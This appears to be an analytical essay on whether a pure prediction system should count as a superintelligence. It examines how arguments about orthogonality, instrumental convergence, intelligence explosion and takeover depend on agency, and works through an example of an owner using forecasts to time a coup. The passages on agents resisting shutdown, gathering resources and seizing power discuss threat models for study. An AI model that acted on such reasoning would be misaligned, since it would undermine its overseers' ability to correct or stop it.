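But the network learned its forecasts from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, which does search, so the search had mostly been done in advance. Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to produce those evaluations one at a time. The network was also clearly weaker than Stockfish. Search can add a lot even to a very good forecaster. In the same tournament, another program, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2418 when it used only its forecasts of who would win and 2858 when it also searched. With a gap of 440 points, the searching version should score about 93 percent against the other.

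Another shortcut is to assume success and ask what plan led to it. The lawyer who asked for the next word of a contract, given that the contract would survive in court, took this shortcut. It avoids listing the plans, but it favors common plans over effective ones. Suppose 90 percent of people with some aim try plan A, which succeeds 1 percent of the time, and 10 percent try plan B, which succeeds 5 percent of the time. Then 0.9 percent of the whole group succeed with A and 0.5 percent succeed with B. Someone who succeeded is therefore more likely to have used A, although B is five times as likely to succeed.

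Ortega and colleagues add that this method brings back the confusion between observed and imposed actions. For example, experts may write "best efforts" mainly for clients who can easily keep such a promise. If so, copying the phrase won't protect a client who can't. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses having a predictor generate plans for people to carry out, warns that asking for more means assuming something less likely, which makes unsafe answers more likely.

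### What a system can do, and what it could do with help

Whether these gaps count against the test case depends on what it means to have an ability. A pianist in a house without a piano still has the ability to play, because she lacks only an instrument. A beginner lacks the skill itself, although she could acquire it through years of lessons. If the planning loop is like the piano, it seems fair to say that the test case already has the ability to achieve goals. If the loop is more like the lessons, the test case only has the potential to acquire that ability.

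The closest real example is V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of video to predict hidden parts of a scene. It isn't strictly a pure predictor, because it predicts an internal summary of the scene and doesn't return probabilities. The researchers then turned it into a system that could control a robot arm. Given a picture of the desired result, a planning loop tried out hundreds of possible movements in the model, refined the most promising, carried out the best and started again. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the arm could grasp objects and put them down elsewhere.

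The addition took less than 62 hours of robot video, under one part in 16,000 of the original training material. But Assran and colleagues had to train a second network as well as add a loop. This network, with about 300 million adjustable numbers, predicted the effects of actions, because the original model had no way to represent what an arm's movement would cause. Zhu notes that predictors trained on passive video average over whatever the people in it happened to do. People also did some of the planning. To move an object, the system needed one picture of the arm holding it, another of the object near its destination and a third of the final result, along with a schedule for switching between them.

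The length of an added program is a poor guide to whether the addition is small. The formula for AIXI's search fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out. Some limit is still needed, because if any addition were allowed, a blank computer would have every ability that software could give it. A better test is to replace each part with something less skilled and see whether the decisions get worse. If guesswork replaced the river authority's predictor, the decisions would become useless, but if a clerk with a calculator replaced the loop, they would stay the same. Nearly all the skill in that case is in the predictor, and the loop only puts it to use. In chess, both parts matter. In a project that runs for years, with options that nobody has listed, much of the skill may lie in thinking of the options and choosing which to examine, and the test case has no part that does either.

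The more generous reading of "ability" helps the test case with only some agency-based definitions, and only partly. It doesn't help when a definition requires a system to actually pursue goals or be autonomous, just as being able to burgle houses doesn't make a locksmith a burglar. It also doesn't help with Legg and Hutter's formula, which applies to the system as it is, because a predictor with a loop attached is a different system. It helps more with their informal definition, an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". With a loop that a programmer could write in an afternoon, the test case could probably outdo any human at decisions with a short list of options and effects that people have measured in trials. This class of decisions is large and valuable, but it leaves out most long projects, and a range of environments without those is hard to call wide.

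## What arguments about superintelligence lose without agency

Most writers who argue about superintelligence have an agent in mind, and some of their arguments fail if the word also covers a system that only predicts. Someone could still choose to call the test case a superintelligence.

The best-known argument that a superintelligence could destroy humanity has, in outline, four steps: people may build one, its goals could be almost anything, nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and it could make itself smarter until nobody could stop it. Replacing "a superintelligence" with the test case shows which steps depend on agency.

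### Orthogonality and systems with no final goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so each point on a graph with these axes represents a possible agent. A system that only predicts has no place on this graph, because every point on the goal axis is a goal and the system has none.

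The thesis doesn't require every intelligent system to have a goal, so the test case doesn't refute it. But the thesis gives no reason to fear the test case, which has no final goal that could turn out to be bad.

A superhuman predictor would even support the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if people could build an oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would use the oracle to predict the outcome of each possible decision, then choose the best one for its goal. Armstrong concludes that the pair would be a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who rejects the thesis must believe that nobody can build an oracle.

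A human-level AI paired with an oracle is more capable than a predictor with a planning loop, because the AI can think of its own options. But it would consider only options that occur to a human-level mind. With the test case as the oracle, the pair would choose extremely well among ordinary ideas but might never come up with an extraordinary one, so it seems a little premature to call the pair a superintelligence.

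The argument about danger also needs more than a possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people defend the modest claim that a badly motivated AI is possible, then treat it as evidence that one is likely. Dropping agency from the definition makes the gap between these claims wider, because the chance that a superintelligence has a harmful goal is

P(it has a goal) × P(the goal is harmful, given that it has one).

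If the definition of superintelligence requires agency, the probability that a superintelligence is an agent is 1. Otherwise, someone has to estimate it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all superintelligences would be agents and that 40 percent of those agents would have harmful goals. The chance that a superintelligence has a harmful goal is then 20 percent. Anyone who widened the definition to include systems that aren't agents but kept the 40 percent estimate would overstate this danger.

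Evidence from current AI doesn't establish that skill and goals are independent in a system that only predicts. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system on almost any reward, even a pointless one, and it may become extremely good at collecting that reward. This suggests that skill and goals are independent in such systems. But Dung adds that this reasoning may not apply to systems trained in other ways, and mentions a claim that purely supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers, can't produce goals at all. Developers might train a system that only predicts this way, using past questions and their outcomes.

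### Why instrumental convergence needs a goal

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

The argument that an agent will try to survive assumes that it has a goal that extends into the future. An agent that still exists next year can do more for that goal, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. A system without a goal lacks this reason. The arguments for the other four aims also depend on having a goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes Stuart Russell, who likewise limits his version to "any entity that has a definite objective".

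Even a modest goal can give a system reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent loses nothing by using resources and has no other use for them, it never has a reason to stop. A predictor with the goal of answering one question accurately could reason in the same way. If it were 99 percent sure of its answer, another thousand computers might raise that to 99.9 percent. Instrumental convergence does not apply to the test case because accuracy is only the standard by which people judge it, not a goal it has.

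Even a goal may not be enough to make a system dangerous. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* summarizes the AI researcher Richard Ngo's account of the risks. Ngo thinks instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behavior only in agents that have goals large enough to benefit from much more power and that would go to extremes to get it.

Ngo breaks this kind of agency into six properties. The system understands that its behavior affects the world, considers long plans, chooses among them by their results, gives weight to distant effects, works as a whole, and changes its plans when circumstances change. Each is a matter of degree. A GPS navigator that sends drivers around a traffic jam has a little of some of them, and a calculator probably has none. The test case might have part of the first, since it has to account for the effects of its own forecasts to predict a bank run accurately.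 It has none of the others in his sense.

Ngo doubts that these properties appear automatically as systems become more intelligent, and suspects that training has to select for them. But he expects commercial pressure to favor agents because they are more useful. Both claims are about what people will build, so they bear on how likely a highly capable system is to be an agent, which a wider definition of superintelligence leaves open.

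### An intelligence explosion with people doing the building

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a machine that designs better machines. A system that only predicts can't do this, but its forecasts could still help people choose which designs to build.

Early evidence suggests that a predictive system could help researchers choose which AI ideas to test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models did no better than guessing, even when they could look up papers, but a system built for the task was right 63.6 percent of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards to train much smaller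 models for the same task.

An accuracy of 63.6 percent is a modest improvement on a coin toss, but the test case would be far more accurate. Suppose that one idea in 50 works, so a laboratory that picks at random has to build about 50 to find one. A forecaster flags 90 percent of the ideas that work and 5 percent of those that don't. The share of flagged ideas that work is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27,

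and the laboratory needs to build fewer than four on average.

A system that predicts which ideas will fail could greatly speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of AI takes 12 months, with six spent on ideas that fail and six on thinking of ideas and training the final system. If each generation of predictor halves only the time lost to failures, later generations take 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, and never less than six. If machines did all the work and each generation halved the whole time, later generations would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would fit into two years. The halving could not continue forever in practice, because training takes time, but Good's argument depends on generations getting shorter in this way.

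The six-month limit could shrink if other AI systems proposed and built the designs. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* suggests using its forecaster to rank ideas inside automated research systems. An intelligence explosion might then be possible, and the predictor might be an important part of it, but the systems inventing the designs would be just as necessary.

### Takeover by the system or by its owner

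*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two main ways in which writers think AI could cause human extinction: accident or misuse, and an AI that adopts goals against human interests. The test case, a purely predictive system, rules out only the second.

Ngo says that an AI might gain power as a means to some other goal, for its own sake, or without aiming for it, for instance because people hand it over. The test case could gain power only in this last way. Officials might follow its forecasts so routinely that human judgment no longer counted. That would be bad, but the system wouldn't resist if officials stopped relying on it.

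The power of whoever owns the forecasts is a more serious problem. In standard decision theory, which Bostrom cites, information is worth the difference between the expected result of the best decision made with it and the best decision made without it. Suppose a general is considering a coup. Success is worth 100 to the general and failure costs 200. With an even chance of success, the expected value is

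0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50,

so the general stays loyal. But suppose the chance is really 90 percent on half of all days and 10 percent on the rest, and only the predictor can tell which days are which. A coup on a good day is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70.

The forecasts turn a loyal general into a rebel who will probably win.

The general doesn't need to be clever. Bostrom remarks that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. But part of the danger comes from the general's monopoly on the forecasts, because a government that also had them could reinforce the palace on the dangerous days.

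The two kinds of takeover also call for different precautions. With a superintelligent agent, researchers worry about giving it the right goals and being able to switch it off. Anyone with access to the power supply could switch off the test case, but its owner might not want to. Setting rules about who may ask it questions, recording what they ask, and publishing some of the answers would probably help more than further work on the predictor's design.

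### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for catastrophe already depends on two meanings of intelligence. They reduce it to two premises:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence but is greater. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion that AI threatens humanity doesn't follow.

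Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help, in their view. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same, which makes premise 2 doubtful. But a purely instrumental system may never get out of control. A chess program, for example, searches for good moves only within the game.

To become dangerous, a game-playing AI would have to think about more than the game and realize, for example, that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a system could realize this but couldn't realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

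Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but it could only compare them by the standard of its current goal. An AI that wants paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips, which it almost never would. A rare exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switched, and promised to make many more if it did.

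Häggström allows for another exception. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on. He is skeptical of this combination of views, but says that if it is true, most of his reply fails. He adds that uncertainty about it alone leaves some risk.

Dung thinks even this exception wouldn't help much. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics favored moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 percent favored internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation with it. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere judgment, so if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgment.

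In an online discussion of *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, readers raised similar objections. One reader offered a computable version of AIXI as an example of a superintelligence with a fixed goal. Another answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it doesn't show what would happen to a system that could, and a co-author agreed. A simpler objection was that, under the orthogonality thesis, an agent can consider any proposition without having to be motivated by it.

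This last objection seems right, and it answers most of the charge. Someone can fully understand why others consider a goal worthless and still pursue it. But Müller and Cannon are right that "intelligence" has more than one meaning in this debate, and the test case has neither of the two kinds they describe. It can't do most of what a general intelligence does, and it doesn't look for means to an end. It only assigns a probability near 1 to the statement "this program cannot win at Go if someone turns it off."

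Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligent AI could have no motivation, and whether such an AI would be an existential risk, but they don't answer either question. With a system that only predicts, the risk would come mainly from its owners and from how people react to its forecasts.

Without agency in the definition, it would also be easy to make the mistake that Müller and Cannon describe. Someone could argue that AI has matched the best human forecasters, so superintelligence is close. They could then add that a superintelligence would resist shutdown, and conclude that people will soon face machines that do. "Superintelligence" here means first an excellent forecaster and then an agent.

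### Understanding a task and being motivated to do it

An early version of Ngo's account proposed a way to avoid this confusion. Ngo observed that Legg's definition of intelligence, the ability to do well on a broad range of tasks, combines understanding how to do a task with being motivated to use that understanding. He used "intelligence" only for the understanding and discussed the motivation separately.

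One commenter welcomed the split because competence and goals seem separable in principle, but warned that a system needs some competence before its behavior reveals any goals. A program that moves at random might have a goal but lack the competence to reach it. In a separate discussion of the definition, another reader gave the example of a child who may do badly on a pattern-matching test for lack of interest and still be very intelligent in the ordinary sense.

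Separating understanding from motivation helps with the test case but doesn't describe it fully. An architect who refuses to work understands design but lacks motivation, so a large enough fee might produce a building. The test case can judge designs but not produce them, so motivation wouldn't be enough. A full description would therefore distinguish judging answers, producing them and being motivated to act on them. An oracle that wrote superhuman designs on request could do the first two without any motivation of its own.

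Separating ability from motivation still has advantages. It lets people use the same word for oracles, tools and agents of similar ability. It also makes ability easier to measure, because an examiner can score ten thousand forecasts without knowing a system's motives, whereas the available tests of agency give conflicting results even for a forecaster that correctly allows for its own influence. And a government that monitors only agents could easily overlook a company that uses a forecasting system to learn before anyone else which banks will fail.

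### Three remedies

People could respond to these difficulties by keeping agency in the definition, by defining superintelligence through ability and stating agency separately, or by replacing the single word with a profile of abilities. The choice affects what a regulator or researcher would count:

| System | Agency in the definition | Ability, with agency stated separately | Profile of abilities |
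|---|---|---|---|
| The test case | Not a superintelligence | A superintelligence if forecasting on every subject is enough; no agency | Forecasting far above any human; no writing or design |
| An oracle that writes superhuman plans on request | Not a superintelligence | A superintelligence; little or no agency | Superhuman planning and writing; does not carry out plans |
| An agent that runs a company better than any human and can do little else | Not a superintelligence | Not a superintelligence; high agency | Superhuman management; other abilities ordinary or poor |
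| An agent that outdoes people at almost everything | A superintelligence | A superintelligence; high agency | Superhuman in nearly every row |

One advantage of keeping agency in the definition is that existing warnings keep their meaning. When Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might eliminate threats to itself, readers don't have to ask whether he means an agent or a system that only predicts. A regulator with few inspectors might also reasonably start with systems that can cause harm without being prompted.

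It is difficult to decide which systems are agents. *Agency is not a natural kind* points out that a system can be an agent in two senses of the word and not in a third. A company could also connect its predictor to a human-level agent overnight, as in Armstrong's argument, and a regulator that counted only agents would have had no record of the predictor until then.

We could define superintelligence by ability and report separately how much agency a system has. Morris and colleagues already do something similar by rating autonomy on its own scale. A minister who read that a system was "superintelligent, without agency" would know to ask who controlled it. If the description were "superintelligent, with high agency", the minister would also ask whether anyone did. Researchers could study how often superintelligence and agency occur together, which they can't do if the definition of superintelligence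 already includes agency.

This remedy doesn't settle which abilities are enough, so people would still disagree about the test case. Planning is also hard to place, because Burnell and colleagues count it as an ability while Ngo counts it as part of agency. The second half of the description could also easily get lost, for example in a headline that keeps "superintelligent" and leaves out "without agency".

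When a system is extraordinary at some things and useless at others, a profile of its abilities would avoid the need for a single verdict. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute leans toward this approach, since it equates general intelligence with the general development of capabilities and counts even the ability to learn as one of them. A regulator could set a separate threshold for each ability. It might, for example, require a license for any system that forecasts wars better than the best human teams, even if the system can't write a sentence.

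But someone would have to choose the abilities and the thresholds, and some abilities may be dangerous only in combination. Ten abilities make 45 pairs, and a regulator could hardly set a sensible rule for each. A treaty to ban superintelligence would need a single threshold that every country could recognize, which a long table of scores doesn't provide.

For general discussion, stating ability and agency separately seems the best of the three. It takes only a few extra words, and it would expose the flaw in arguing that a machine will resist shutdown because it forecasts well. A regulator would probably need at least part of the profile as well. Two systems might be equally accurate and both lack agency, but if one forecasts only crop yields and the other only mutinies, a government would have much more reason to restrict access to the second.
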